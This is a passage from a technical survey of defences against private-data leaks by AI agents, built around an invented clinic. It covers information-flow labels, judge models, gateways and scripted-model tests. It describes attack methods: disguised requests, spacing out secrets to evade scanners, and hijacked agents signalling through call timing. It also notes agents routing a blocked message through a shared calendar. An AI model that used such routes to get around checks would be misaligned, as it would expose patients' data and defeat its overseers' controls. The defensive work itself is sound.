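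An agent's choices can reveal data even when the data itself is hidden, as when the agent times a return trip to fit the patient's dialysis. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would block almost every outside action once the agent had read something secret. But *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) argues that the guarantee is weakest in systems like these, where data can easily become instructions and an agent's choices can carry a lot of information.

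Later work tries to make labels more precise or exceptions less frequent. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds the inputs that influenced a reply, then regenerates the reply from those inputs alone. The new reply can safely have a looser label because it was generated without the other inputs. *Sightline* (2026) estimates which inputs flowed into each tool call and drops the labels of the others. With a small model, it removed half of the unnecessary labels, but it missed flows in 3.9% of episodes. For the clinic, a missed flow could produce an email that contains the diagnosis but lacks its label.

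Kolluri and colleagues focus on how often the agent interrupts a person. Their agent, Prudentia, is built on FIDES but is also given the rules, so it can take them into account when planning. It needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than earlier designs. Part of the reduction comes from approving data instead of actions. If an outside email lists ten jobs, the user can vouch for the email once instead of answering ten separate requests. Kolluri and colleagues deliberately don't offer this shortcut for secrets, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends on the message and the recipient. *Agent libOS* (2026) follows the same reasoning and limits each approval to a single release of one exact text from one sender to one destination. A clinic's approval to send the diagnosis to the specialist would not cover sending it anywhere else.

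### FlowSeal and PrivacyChecker

FlowSeal (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026, *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*) combines labels with a model that judges meaning. It is designed for personal assistants that hold someone's private records while other people ask for them. The owner's records are labeled with who may receive them. Ordinary software, called the interceptor, examines every call that writes or shares data. It allows approved recipients and refuses blacklisted ones. For anyone else, it sends the protected records and the proposed message, but never the conversation, to a separate model, which replies with a single word, safe or blocked.

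PrivacyChecker, an earlier defence, also uses a model as a judge, but the judge reads the agent's whole record of actions, including the other party's words. It only gives advice, so nothing stops the message if the agent ignores it. PrivacyChecker therefore depends on both the judge and the agent, whereas FlowSeal depends on its labels, its interceptor and a checker with a narrow task.

Shim and colleagues tested FlowSeal in simulation against people who tried to get private facts without openly asking for them. Some presented the disclosure as joint work on a shared document. Others asked the agent to correct a list, which revealed the true entries because the agent kept them. Still others split the request and the disclosure between two channels. With a carefully written privacy prompt, the agent disclosed 52.2%, 75.6% and 43.8% of the sensitive items, respectively. With FlowSeal, it disclosed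 0.5%, 2.3% and 2.2%.

The next table shows the results of removing parts of FlowSeal in the shared-document scenario. The last column gives the share of harmless tasks the agent completed.

| Version | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Complete FlowSeal | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| No instructions to the agent | 8.8% | 74.4% |
| No interceptor | 28.4% | 81.2% |
| Checker always answers "blocked" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
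| Checker always answers "safe" | 24.9% | 79.4% |

FlowSeal treats every protected record as present in the context from the start, which is the most extreme form of label creep. Its labels alone would block every message to an unfamiliar recipient, which explains the zero in the fourth row. The checker therefore decides what gets out, and the paper's formal guarantee does not cover cases where the checker wrongly returns "safe". The second row also casts doubt on the design's assumption that the agent's instructions are helpful but not essential to security.

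None of the harmless tasks required private information. In a separate test, the owner of the records was willing to consent to their disclosure, so sharing them was the right outcome. FlowSeal shared 32.7% of the records, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences, partly because its agent asked for consent less often. This result matters more to the clinic than the 72.4%, because a taxi booking needs the address.

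Shim and colleagues also ran a small test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, using the approach based on correcting a list. With PrivacyChecker, 34.7% of the sensitive items leaked, and 48% of runs leaked at least one. With FlowSeal, nothing leaked. The test counted only facts that appeared word for word in Notion, so it would have missed paraphrases. FlowSeal cost about $0.052 per run and PrivacyChecker about $0.042. FlowSeal made 24.3 model calls per run, compared with 10.3 for PrivacyChecker, mostly because the agent rewrote messages that the interceptor had blocked. The simulated trial did not include PrivacyChecker, so there is no PrivacyChecker figure to compare with FlowSeal's 72.4% task success.

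### PRISM and the secret that never gets finished

*PRISM* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) is designed to stop a secret while the model is still writing it, whereas a check on outgoing calls acts after the message is written. A model produces text in short pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next token. When it copies a password, it gives each next token a probability close to 1. PRISM combines this sign with others, such as text in the format of an access key, into a risk score between 0 and 1. It lets a token through if the score is below 0.30, masks it if the score is between 0.30 and 0.60, and stops the output if the score is higher.

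Tapwal and colleagues tested PRISM with four cooperating agents on 2,000 invented tasks in which the agents could reach passwords and keys. Without a defence, 71.2% of tasks ended with a secret in the final output. The strongest alternative, a trained model that marks secrets in finished text, reduced this to 15.0%. With PRISM, they observed no leaks. They report a precision of 1.000, meaning no false alarms, but a recall of only 0.712.

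According to the paper's discussion, recall counts suspicious stretches of text, while the leak rate counts tasks whose final output contains a complete secret. A detector can therefore miss more than a quarter of its targets and still prevent every leak. Suppose the agents' drafts contain ten fragments of a password and PRISM catches seven. Its recall is 0.7, but removing those seven keeps the password from appearing whole, so the task doesn't count as a leak. A final output containing half the password wouldn't count either, although it could help someone guess the rest.

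The paper isn't consistent about this recall. An appendix defines it as the share of leaking tasks in which PRISM's monitoring stepped in before a final text search. The search must then have caught the rest, but Tapwal and colleagues report that it added nothing. The figure 0.712 is also exactly the share of tasks that leaked without a defence (1,424 of 2,000). They may have divided the number of caught leaks by the number of all tasks instead of the number of leaking tasks. The true recall would then be 1. It is harder to reconcile the paper's report that 89.3% of outputs passed unmodified with its report that 67.9% had a risk score high enough for PRISM to stop them. Someone else needs to reproduce the result of zero leaks before a developer relies on it.

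Even if the result holds, PRISM would do little to protect the clinic's diagnosis. It should detect a model copying insurance number 4417-QX-902, but a model that writes "weak after treatment" is composing a sentence rather than copying a fixed string. The full version also needs the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. A text-only version had a leak rate of 1.4% in a smaller test.

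### Fixed rules or a model's judgement

Rules that follow labels work regardless of wording. If the diagnosis was in the context, "weak after treatment" carries the diagnosis's label just as "dialysis patient" does. Rules that search the text are far weaker. In Tapwal and colleagues' tests, putting a space after every four characters of a secret reduced one scanner's detection rate from 98.6% to 4.1%. A model can detect a reworded fact, but not reliably, and Shim and colleagues report that their checker failed mainly on paraphrases.

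Label rules make up for this by blocking too much, as the AgentDojo results show. Judges also block harmless messages, such as one that mentions a protected record without revealing anything in it. *SafeFlow* (Dai, Ying and colleagues, 2026) combines the two methods. A model labels the risky parts of a request, software carries the labels from agent to agent, and fixed rules decide whether the final action may go ahead. The rules can't make up for a label that the model failed to attach. Across four benchmarks of harmful requests, SafeFlow's false positive rate was 4.6% to 7.2%, compared with 8.1% to 18.6% for three defences that rely more on models' judgement. Harmful requests still succeeded 12.7% of the time, down from 69.3% without a defence.

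Comparing two sets of readers takes almost no computing time, though someone has to write the labels and keep them current. Judges make every run slower and more expensive. SafeFlow added 3.7 model calls and 8.8 seconds to each harmful workflow, and FlowSeal raised the cost of a simulated run from $0.092 to $0.109.

A set of permitted readers is also harder to manipulate than a judge, because no wording can add the taxi firm to the set. In the Gmail and Notion test, PrivacyChecker's judge accepted a disclosure as part of coordinating treatment, a description it had taken from the other party's page. FlowSeal removes most of this influence by not showing its judge the conversation, but the judge must still read the proposed message, which an outsider may also have shaped.

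A designer therefore has to decide whether a judge may approve a message that the rules would block. The checkers in FlowSeal and *GIF* (2026) can both do this, though *GIF*'s first estimates how strongly each labelled token influenced the output. Allowing such approvals reduces label creep, but a mistaken approval leaks information. *Agent libOS* lets a judge veto a message or refer it to a person, but never approve one, so a mistaken judge can't override the rules. For the clinic, the reader check could decide on messages made of labelled fields, with a judge as a second barrier for free text. When the rules block a message that seems necessary, a staff member should decide.

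### Every route out of the system

A check protects only the routes that pass through it. The clinic's agent may be able to send email, edit a calendar shared with the taxi firm, search the web and run short programs. If the harness checks only email and blocks a message, the agent may put the same note in the calendar. This can happen without an attack, because agents often look for another way to finish a task when a tool returns an error.

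One solution is to send all tool calls through a single gateway. *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026), a master's thesis at Brown University, describes SAMOS, a gateway for tools connected through MCP. The developer lists SAMOS in the agent's settings in place of the tools, so the agent can reach them only through the gateway. Each tool has a high or low confidentiality label for what it reads and another for what it writes. SAMOS tracks the session's confidentiality level and blocks calls that break the policy. It would not check calls to a tool that someone connects directly to the agent.

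SAMOS is easier to set up than FIDES because it labels whole tools instead of individual fields, but this makes label creep worse. The patient lookup reads confidential data and the taxi booking writes to an outsider, so a policy against high-to-low flows would block every booking that followed a lookup. If the clinic has a separate, narrower lookup for taxis, it can label that lookup low. Ntousakis suggests a similar split between tools for public and private files. People have to write all the SAMOS labels by hand. The evidence for SAMOS is a single case study of an attack on a GitHub tool.

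A gateway can let some calls run unchecked even if every call passes through it. FlowSeal's interceptor checks calls that write or share data, but it runs reading tools and unrecognised tools without checking what they send. Web search counts as a reading tool, so a search for "wheelchair taxi for dialysis patient" sends the diagnosis to the search company unchecked. A harness would close both gaps if it blocked unlisted tools and treated the input to every outside tool as an outgoing message.

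Replies to the user need the same checks as tool calls. Costa and colleagues check tool calls but assume that replies are harmless, which is reasonable only if the user may see everything the agent has read. A receptionist, for example, may be allowed to book taxis but not to read diagnoses, so the agent's replies to the receptionist should be checked like messages to any other recipient.

Labels must also stay attached when data is stored or passed between agents. NeuroTaint keeps them with saved notes, and a gate must do the same, or a note about dialysis will be treated as unrestricted in the next session. *SPA* (2026) extends flow control to agents that persist from one query to the next. When several agents work together, one may read the record, another rewrite it and a third send the email, and no single step looks wrong. SafeFlow holds back irreversible actions until it has checked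 the whole path from source to sink. A developer can test any of these checks for gaps by having a scripted model request each forbidden route in turn.

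## How a scripted model replaces a live one in a test

A developer using a scripted model decides in advance what the clinic's agent will try to do. When the receptionist asks for a taxi, the harness builds the context and sends it to the scripted model as usual. The scripted model returns a prepared tool call for a patient lookup. The harness then runs the lookup, stores the result and applies its checks, as it would with a live model.

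Flow AI's *Testing*, a guide to one company's agent harness, describes the same division. Routing, tool calls, approval rules and storage run for real, and only the model's decisions come from the script. The tools therefore have real effects, so a test of the booking would order an actual taxi unless the developer pointed the booking tool at a dummy firm. The lookup also needs a database of invented patients.

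A live model might take a route that leaks information in one run and avoid it in the next. In *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents*, Kohl, Kruse and colleagues (2026) note that getting a live model to call a particular tool can take repeated attempts. A scripted model calls the tool every time, almost instantly and without a provider's fee.

### Where the prepared replies come from

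Developers can prepare the replies in several ways.

| Kind | Source of each reply | Use in the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed reply | The same text every time | Check that the harness stores and delivers a reply |
| Queue | A list, in order | Look the patient up, hand off, then confirm |
| Function | Code that reads the context and works out a reply | Copy whatever the lookup returned into the booking |
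| Full replay | A recording of an earlier run, for every model and tool call | Repeat a booking that went wrong |
| Partial replay | The recording for some calls, while the others run for real | Repeat that booking with a repaired tool |

A queue returns the same sequence whatever the context contains, so it suits the paired test in which the developer changes only the diagnosis. A function is a poor choice for that test because, if it copies the context, its output will change along with the diagnosis. But a function, unlike a queue, can pass on data that the harness supplied during the test.

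What a scripted model does after its last reply can also affect whether a test catches a fault. LangChain's *Unit testing* describes two stand-ins for Python. GenericFakeChatModel goes through its list once and fails if the harness requests another reply, while FakeListChatModel starts again from the top. Suppose a fault makes the harness call the model once too often, which sends the patient's record to the provider again. GenericFakeChatModel would stop the test, but FakeListChatModel would supply another reply and the test might pass.

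### What current test tools offer

Pydantic AI, a Python framework for agents, has two stand-ins for a live model. Pydantic's *Unit testing* explains that, by default, TestModel calls every tool the agent has, with arguments that fit the required types but mean nothing. In the guide's weather example, it calls the forecast tool with a city named "a" and a date in the past. The code for future dates never runs, so half of the tool goes untested. In the clinic, TestModel would probably look up a patient who doesn't exist, so the tool would return no diagnosis that could leak.

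FunctionModel replaces the live model with a function the developer writes, which receives the messages so far and returns the next reply. Pydantic also provides a way to swap the model without editing the application, a log of the messages in the latest run, and a setting that blocks real model requests. The block is useful in a leak test because a forgotten live call would send the test data to a provider. A function written for ordinary replies can't serve a harness that streams them piece by piece, so the developer has to supply a second function for streaming.

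The JavaScript edition of LangChain's *Unit testing* describes fakeModel, a stand-in model with a queue that can hold text, tool calls, errors and functions in any order. fakeModel records every message and option it receives, even on calls where it returns an error. But when the application requests structured output, fakeModel returns whatever the developer configured, whether or not it matches the required format. A test that uses this feature therefore can't show whether a typed handoff would reject an extra diagnosis field.

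Junjo, another toolkit for agents, offers ScriptedModelDriver, a queue of replies and errors that keeps an unchangeable copy of each request. Junjo never retries a call or repairs a reply behind the scenes, so each step of the script matches exactly one model call, which makes it easy to tell which request to inspect. According to its documentation, scripted answers test the wiring and error handling but not a live model's accuracy.

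The OpenAI Agents SDK has a fake model for its own tests. Morph's copy of the test folder contains this model alongside files named for handoff history, filters and sessions, the parts of a harness where the clinic's data could spread. Temporal, which makes software for long-running workflows, offers a test model for the same SDK that returns replies from a list. The SDK passes this model the instructions, input, tools and possible handoffs on each call. But the developer's function that produces the reply takes no arguments, so it can't copy anything from the context into the reply.

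### Test 1: what the taxi firm receives

The next three tests use an invented patient, Ana Reyes of 12 Mill Lane, whose diagnosis is the canary "Quistmar nephropathy", a made-up disease.

The first test uses a single agent that looks Ana up and books the taxi itself. The script is a function that copies the lookup's entire result into the notes, as the most careless model possible would.

```
model = function(context):
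    if context has no lookup result:
        call lookup_patient("Ana Reyes")
    else if context has no booking result:
        r = lookup result
        call book_taxi(r.name, r.address, r.time, notes = all of r)
    else:
        reply "Booked"
```

run("Book a taxi for Ana Reyes on Thursday")

assert dummy_firm received 1 booking
assert "Quistmar" not in dummy_firm.bookings
```

Before the developer fixes anything, the second assertion fails because the lookup returned the diagnosis and the harness delivered the notes. If the developer narrows the lookup to three fields, the same script has no diagnosis to copy and the test passes.

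A queue would be misleading here because the developer would have to type "Quistmar nephropathy" into the prepared booking. The test would then keep failing after the lookup was fixed, since the phrase would now come from the script.

The test inspects what the dummy firm received rather than what the model requested. If the repair is a check on outgoing messages, the scripted model will still request a booking that includes the forbidden notes, and the check should block it. The script then needs one more step that responds to the refusal by booking without the notes. Otherwise the first assertion, that a taxi was booked, will fail. The test needs this assertion because a harness could avoid leaking the notes by sending nothing at all.

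### Test 2: what the next agent receives

The second test restores the handoff between agents. Each agent gets its own scripted model, and a queue of replies is enough for each one because the harness, not the model, passes the old messages to the next agent.

```
lookup_model = queue:
    call lookup_patient("Ana Reyes")
    hand off to booking_agent("Ana Reyes", "12 Mill Lane", "Thursday 9:00")
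booking_model = queue:
    reply "Done"

run("Book a taxi for Ana Reyes on Thursday")

context = booking_model.requests[0]
assert "12 Mill Lane" in context
assert "Quistmar" not in context
```

The second assertion fails if the harness passes on the full history, as the OpenAI Agents SDK does by default. The scripted handoff contains only the three fields the booking agent needs, but the harness sends the lookup result along with it. The booking agent never contacts the taxi firm in this test, so the failure shows that the result was exposed inside the clinic. That exposure counts as a leak only if the clinic treats its own agents as separate recipients.

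The first assertion fails if a repair removes too much. A filter that deleted the entire history, including the handoff's three fields, would keep the diagnosis from the booking agent but also leave the agent without an address.

The lookup has to return all five fields during this test, even if the clinic has already limited it to fewer. Otherwise, the diagnosis would never reach the history, and the test would pass even though the harness still shared all the data it had.

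### Test 3: what the next patient's session receives

The third test keeps the stored state between two sessions. The developer adds a second patient, Ben Okoro, to the database and sends both requests from the same desk. The lookup again returns all five fields.

```
model = queue:
    call lookup_patient("Ana Reyes")
    reply "Done"
    reply "Done"
    reply "Done"

first = new_booking(desk 3, "Book a taxi for Ana Reyes")
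new_booking(desk 3, "Book a taxi for Ben Okoro")
follow_up(first, "Make it half an hour later")

second_context = model.requests[2]
assert "Ben Okoro" in second_context
assert "Quistmar" not in second_context
assert "Ana Reyes" not in second_context
assert "Ana Reyes" in model.requests[3]
```

Ana's session makes the first two requests, because the harness calls the model again after the lookup. Requests are numbered from zero, so Ben's context is request 2. If the harness stores histories under the desk number, the assertion about "Quistmar" fails before Ben's agent has done anything. The test also searches for Ana's name, so it will still detect a mixed-up history if someone later narrows the lookup. The last assertion checks that Ana's history is still available for her own follow-up, so a store that saved nothing would fail the test.

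The test must let the harness choose the session key. In LangChain's guide, a test keeps histories in a temporary store and supplies an identifier such as "session-1" with each message. If the clinic's test supplied "session-1" for Ana and "session-2" for Ben, it would bypass the faulty code that turns a desk number into a key.

### Traces and assertions in two agents at work

Kohl and colleagues build tests like these from three parts. Scripted replies make the model's behaviour repeatable. Traces, which are structured logs, record each model call, tool call and memory access. Assertions compare the trace with what the developer expected, and a failed assertion stops the release. One test they suggest for an agent's memory checks whether one user can reach another user's data.

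The first case is an agent that helps drivers with their cars. In one test, a scripted model greets the driver and calls the tools that fetch the car's status and the customer's record. The test then switches to a live model, and the driver asks for winter tyres. The assertions check that the agent listed the available appointments and booked one with the right details. Scripting the opening lets the developer bring the conversation to the point they want to examine without relying on a live model to get there.

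Their second case is an agent that investigates faults in cloud services. The developers replaced tool results as well, so they could invent a fault, such as a changed network rule, without causing one. They then checked whether the agent found the invented cause.

These examples mostly confirm that an expected tool call happened. A leak test also has to check that no other call contained the data, because an agent can make the correct booking and still send the diagnosis in a second message.

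The evidence for the method is limited. The researchers report that their developers found faults faster and could test more often, but they didn't compare teams with and without such tests. The driver agent's automated tests ran 96% of the code measured, but code can run without a test checking what it sent. Kohl and colleagues also warn against replacing every part of a system, since a test made only of stand-ins shows little about how the real parts work together.

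### Chronicle: replaying a failure with new code

Chawla and Koul (2026) measured that problem in *Chronicle*. Chronicle records the input and output at each boundary in a run, meaning each point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or decides where to route the work. A developer can later replay the whole run from the record, or run some boundaries live with new code and replay the rest. Chawla and Koul call the second option cut-point replay, a form of partial replay.

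The tests cover six failures, each with a recorded run, a faulty tool and a repaired one. In one, a customer wanted to sell about $1,000 of shares, but the agent mistook the amount for a number of shares and the tool sold 1,000 of them for about $190,000. The cut-point test replays the model's original request and runs the actual tool. The faulty tool makes the sale and fails the test, while the repaired tool refuses it and passes.

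All six tests gave the right result for the faulty tool, the repaired tool and a version with a harmless edit. A comparison test that replayed every recorded output failed all three versions in all six cases. It never ran the tool, so it returned the recorded bad sale even after the repair.

Chawla and Koul then made 192 small changes to the repaired tools, such as reversing a comparison. Cut-point tests detected 51 of them, and the comparison test detected none. Most of the undetected changes had no effect on the recorded input, and none let the recorded unsafe action through. But each recording covers one input, so a change that would cause harm with a different order could still pass.

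Recording added a median of 23 microseconds per boundary crossing. Full replay gave identical results over 20 repetitions, and replaying all six incidents took 3.5 milliseconds. These results show that the replay mechanism works. But the agents in the benchmark used a simulated model that always gave the same answers, so the repetitions don't show how well Chronicle can reproduce a failure from a live model whose outputs vary. In the cut-point tests, even the model's second call, which ran "live", went to the simulated model. A real model might react to the repaired tool's refusal in several ways, including trying another tool.

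The separate timing test with a live model, Qwen3.5 4B, showed no detectable slowdown, but it didn't test replay. The six incidents had only three steps each, with no loops, retries or routing among several agents. Chronicle can't yet record parallel tool calls as parallel. If the developer forgets to mark a call to a changing source, that call runs live during a replay. Chronicle detects when the harness calls a boundary more or fewer times than before, but not when the same calls happen in a different order.

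### A changed context can receive an old reply

Other tools record the web traffic between an agent and its model. LangChain's *Integration testing* recommends VCR.py, a Python library that saves each request and response in a file called a cassette and returns the saved responses on later runs. *Deterministic AI Testing with Session Recording in cagent* describes a similar feature in Docker's agent software. This feature also normalizes the random tool-call identifiers that would otherwise prevent a new request from matching a saved one.

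Tests don't always fail when a developer changes a prompt, although LangChain warns that they will because the cassette is out of date. VCR.py's *Configuration* lists the method and the web address, but not the body, as the parts of a request that must match by default. The context is in the body, so if a new version of the harness adds the diagnosis to the context, the request can still match. The old reply then comes back, and a test that checks only the reply passes.

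A developer can turn on body matching, which makes the test fail after any change to the context. This would catch the added diagnosis, but also harmless changes of wording. An assertion that searches each outgoing request for the canary is more precise. The developer can put this search in a before_record_request function, which VCR.py runs on every new request before matching it. Searching VCR.py's own list of requests would miss the added diagnosis, because that list holds the requests from the recording.

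### Keeping secrets out of recordings

A recording can also leak private information. If the clinic records a real booking, the file contains the context with Ana's diagnosis and insurance number, and perhaps the key the clinic uses to pay for the model. Developers usually commit test files to a shared code repository, so everyone with access to the code can read the recording long after the session has ended.

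The safest course is to record only data about invented patients. Access keys must still be real during recording, and LangChain's sample settings remove them from request headers and web addresses. The settings don't change the body, so a diagnosis or password returned by a tool would remain in the recorded file.

VCR.py added a broader option in version 9.2.0, according to its *Changelog*. The developer lists each secret with a placeholder, and VCR.py replaces the secret wherever it appears in the address, headers or bodies. It puts the real value back when it loads the file. According to VCR.py's *Advanced Features*, the search misses a secret written in a different encoding unless the developer lists that form too, and it misses secrets inside compressed responses unless the developer has the responses decompressed first.

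Removing fields by name works less well for agents. By default, VCR.py's filter for request bodies checks only top-level fields, although a newer setting extends it to nested ones. A diagnosis usually appears within a message's text and has no field name of its own, so the filter would have to delete the whole message, including the evidence the test needs. A custom function that edits the text before VCR.py saves it can remove just the diagnosis.

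Chronicle removes secrets before it stores anything, which protects the file but can hide leaks in later tests. If it has replaced "Quistmar nephropathy" with a placeholder, a replay that takes the lookup result from the recording will never produce the word "Quistmar", so a test that searches for that word will pass even if the harness leaks the diagnosis. The test should search for the placeholder instead. An invented diagnosis avoids this problem because it can stay in the recording. Before committing the file, the developer can search it for every real key and password used during the run.

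## What tests with scripted models can and cannot show

The scripted tests of Ana Reyes's booking show what the clinic's harness does when a model behaves in a particular way. They don't show how often a live model would behave that way. The risk of a leak depends on both, and a short formula separates them:

P(leak given c) = Σ P(a given c) × L(a)

Here c is the context that the harness sends to the model at one step, and a is one output the model might return, such as a booking with certain words in the notes. P(a given c) is the chance of that output. L(a) is 1 if the harness lets the output leak and 0 if it doesn't. The sum covers every possible output. A script fixes a, so the developer can run the harness to find L(a), but finding P(a given c) requires a live model.

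Suppose the lookup has returned a dialysis patient's full record, and the clinic has added a check that blocks any booking mentioning dialysis. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Model output a | P(a given c) | L(a) without the check | L(a) with the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booking with only the three allowed fields | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Booking with "dialysis patient" in the notes | 0.07 | 1 | 0 |
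| Booking with "weak after treatment" in the notes | 0.02 | 1 | 1 |
| Diagnosis in a calendar shared with the taxi firm | 0.01 | 1 | 1 |

The check reduces the risk from 10% to 3%. The developer could fill in the last two columns by running four scripts, but could not get the probabilities from any number of scripts. If the clinic switched to a model that wrote "weak after treatment" in 30% of bookings, the risk would rise to about 31%, but all four scripted tests would give the same results.

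An agent usually takes several steps, and each output changes the context for the next one. With the tools' results held fixed, the chance of a particular sequence is

P(a₁ given c₁) × P(a₂ given c₂) × … × P(aₙ given cₙ)

where c₂ depends on a₁, c₃ depends on a₁ and a₂, and so on. The risk for the whole run is the total probability of the sequences that leak. In the clinic, a blocked booking adds an error message to the context. If the model responds to that error by moving the note to the shared calendar one time in five, the 7% of bookings that the check blocked produce another 1.4% of leaks, and the total rises from 3% to 4.4%. A script exposes this route only if the developer thought of writing it.

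A test can also script the opening and then switch to a live model, as Kohl and colleagues did with their car agent. Repeating the live part many times estimates P(a given c), but only for the context that the scripted opening produced.

### What one scripted run can settle

Some faults occur before the model replies, so a test with a scripted model can detect them. If the harness puts Ana's record in Ben Okoro's context, the request shows the exposure whatever the model replies, and the developer knows what to fix. The test can't show how likely a leak to Ben's driver is, because a live model might ignore Ana's record.

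If the same test passes, it shows only that the harness kept Ana's and Ben's histories apart when their bookings came one after the other from the same desk. The test doesn't cover two bookings made at the same moment, or a reused connection like the one behind the 2023 ChatGPT fault.

If a gate blocks a scripted attempt to send the diagnosis to the taxi firm, the test shows only that the gate blocks that call in that situation. To guarantee that the gate blocks every call of that kind, the developer has to cover the whole class, which is sometimes possible by brute force. Suppose a tool can send any combination of the record's five fields to the taxi firm, the specialist or the insurer, and the gate's decision depends only on the fields and the recipient. There are 2⁵ × 3 = 96 combinations, so a developer can script them all and check each result against the sets of fields that the recipient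 is allowed to receive.

A free-text notes field makes the list endless. The developer then needs an argument about the code, such as a proof that the harness compares every message's label with its recipient before sending it. The proof would also have to cover how data is labeled and show that every outgoing route includes this comparison. Removing an option from the tool, such as the choice of clinic, can make the proof much simpler.

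The least informative test uses a script that never overshares. If the scripted model books the taxi with only the name, address and time, there is nothing extra to leak, so the test would pass even with no protection. It confirms that bookings work but cannot show whether a live model would overshare.

Red Hat's *Behavioral testing for AI agents* (2026) makes the same distinction for tests in general. Tests that use a stand-in for the model can catch mistakes in how the agent retries, reads replies and assembles prompts. They can't catch a model that chooses the wrong tool or puts personal data in a tool's arguments, and the agent's reply may look normal when this happens.

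### Assuming the worst about the model

The careless function in the clinic's first test is a worst-case script that always copies the whole record into the notes. The harness must prevent the leak even when the model overshares every time, so the test doesn't depend on how often a real model would. But the script covers only one way of leaking.

*Sapien* (Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy engine that extends the same idea to every sequence of tool calls an agent could make. Before the agent starts work, a model reads the user's request and the tools' documentation and writes a policy for that task, specifying which calls the agent may make, in what order and with what arguments. Software then checks each call against the policy. For the clinic, a policy might allow a lookup of Ana Reyes followed by one booking, with the name, address and time taken from the lookup's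 result and the notes left empty. Because the notes must be empty, this policy would block both "weak after treatment" and "dialysis patient".

Many security tests measure how often an agent follows planted hostile instructions, so the results depend on both the policy's strength and the model's own resistance. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. In the formula, this means ignoring P and looking for any sequence with L = 1.

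They made equally pessimistic assumptions about the rest of the system. A Sapien policy can have a model answer a narrow question, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document, and they assumed the answer was always yes. A policy can also leave a gap for a model to fill in later, for instance after the agent has read a to-do list. They assumed the filled-in part allowed everything if an attacker could have altered that list.

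They then judged each case in up to four steps:

1. If the attack needed a tool that the policy completely forbade, it failed.
2. If the benchmark supplied a working attack and the policy allowed it, the attack succeeded.
3. Otherwise, a model that could see the policy and the attacker's goal searched for a sequence that would work.
4. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

On AgentDojo's 949 cases, Sapien's policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2% of attacks, depending on which model wrote them. Simple lists of allowed tools blocked 82.7% to 86.8%. Toolathlon has longer tasks, and there the researchers chose attacks that misused tools the task needed. With policies written by Gemini 3.8 Flash, Sapien blocked 64.6% of 212 attacks, while the tool lists blocked 32.4%. Agents with a policy completed only one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than agents without one.

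More than 80% of the attacks that got through on each benchmark depended on meaning, which a fixed rule can't judge. Most of these used text that the agent wrote, such as the body of a message. The clinic's notes field would have the same weakness if a policy allowed free text there. Sapien also can't check the agent's final reply, because sending it involves no tool call. One AgentDojo attack, in which the agent only had to output a sentence, accounted for 36% of the successful cases. A hijacked agent could also signal a secret through the timing or order of permitted calls, which Sapien doesn't try to prevent.

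Testing a policy against a finite set of scripts can show that it fails, since one harmful sequence getting through is enough, but can't show that it will block every harmful sequence. Tiffany and colleagues could rule out every sequence when the policy forbade a tool the attack needed. In some other cases they relied on their own judgement, so their results are not a formal proof. The results also cover only the policies that the models wrote in those runs, and the same model might write a looser policy next time.

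These percentages are not leak rates, because an agent may never attempt a sequence that its policy allows. The analysis assumes that the tools behave as documented and that every tool call passes through Sapien, which a developer can check with scripts.

### What scripts can do for each kind of leak

| Leak | A script can establish | A script can only illustrate | A script cannot address |
|---|---|---|---|
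| Between tools | Which fields the lookup returns, and whether the harness blocks a given call | What the taxi firm would receive from a model that copied everything | How often a live model copies too much |
| In a handoff | What history the harness gives the next agent | What would happen if the first agent mentioned the diagnosis in its message | What a live agent would write, and whether the next agent would repeat it |
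| In a summary | Whether the harness carries a separately stored limit into the next context | What would follow from a summary that lost "do not tell the taxi firm why" | How often a live model drops or weakens a limit, and whether the next agent obeys one |
| Between sessions | Whether one patient's data enters another's context in the tested situation | What would happen if a model saved a private note to shared memory | Whether a live model would save that note or use it in the wrong task |

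Scripts are least useful for summaries, because the model writes the text that causes the leak. A scripted summary that omits the receptionist's instruction is the developer's guess about what a model might do. The scripted summary can still test a safeguard, such as a harness that stores the instruction separately and adds it to every handoff.

### How a script can mislead

A queue returns the same responses whatever the context contains, so a test can pass even when the prompt is broken. Suppose a developer accidentally deletes the standing instruction to give the taxi firm only what the driver needs. A live model might start adding the diagnosis, but the queue would still return a booking without it. An assertion that the instruction is in the context would catch the deletion, but not a new wording that models follow less reliably.

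*Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows* (2026) measured how well several sets of tests detected deliberately introduced faults, including dropped or swapped instructions. The most thorough set caught all of these, because agents with the wrong instructions passed work along different routes. A less thorough set caught 62.8% of the swaps and 37.8% of the drops. A scripted model would have taken the same route each time, so the tests would have had no change to detect.

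Tool descriptions also affect what a model does. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) calls for test stand-ins that also simulate how these descriptions influence an agent's reasoning. A fixed script can't do this, and a developer would have to check a more elaborate stand-in against live models before trusting it.

Scripts also tend to leave out live-model behavior that the harness may handle badly. A model may request two lookups at once, and a harness that matches the results to the wrong requests could put Ben's address in Ana's booking. A script with one call per reply never runs the code that does this matching. A model may refuse to handle a medical record, and the harness might then forward the whole conversation to a support queue. Or the model may return a malformed tool call, and the harness might copy the patient's details into an error report. A developer can script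 each of these cases, but only after thinking of it or finding it in a recording of a live run.

Even a realistic script goes out of date. If the booking tool gains a "message to driver" field, an old script will never fill it in, although a live model might. Red Hat notes that a new prompt or model version can change which tools an agent chooses even when the code stays the same, and that expected answers need review after such changes. For a scripted test, that review means comparing the script with recent live runs, especially when the clinic changes its model.

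### Evidence from stand-ins in ordinary software

A mock is a stand-in for part of a program. Programmers have long used mocks for databases, payment services and other systems that are awkward to test with. Some tests also check how the program used the mock, including how many calls it made and with what arguments. A leak test makes the same kind of check when it searches what the dummy taxi firm received.

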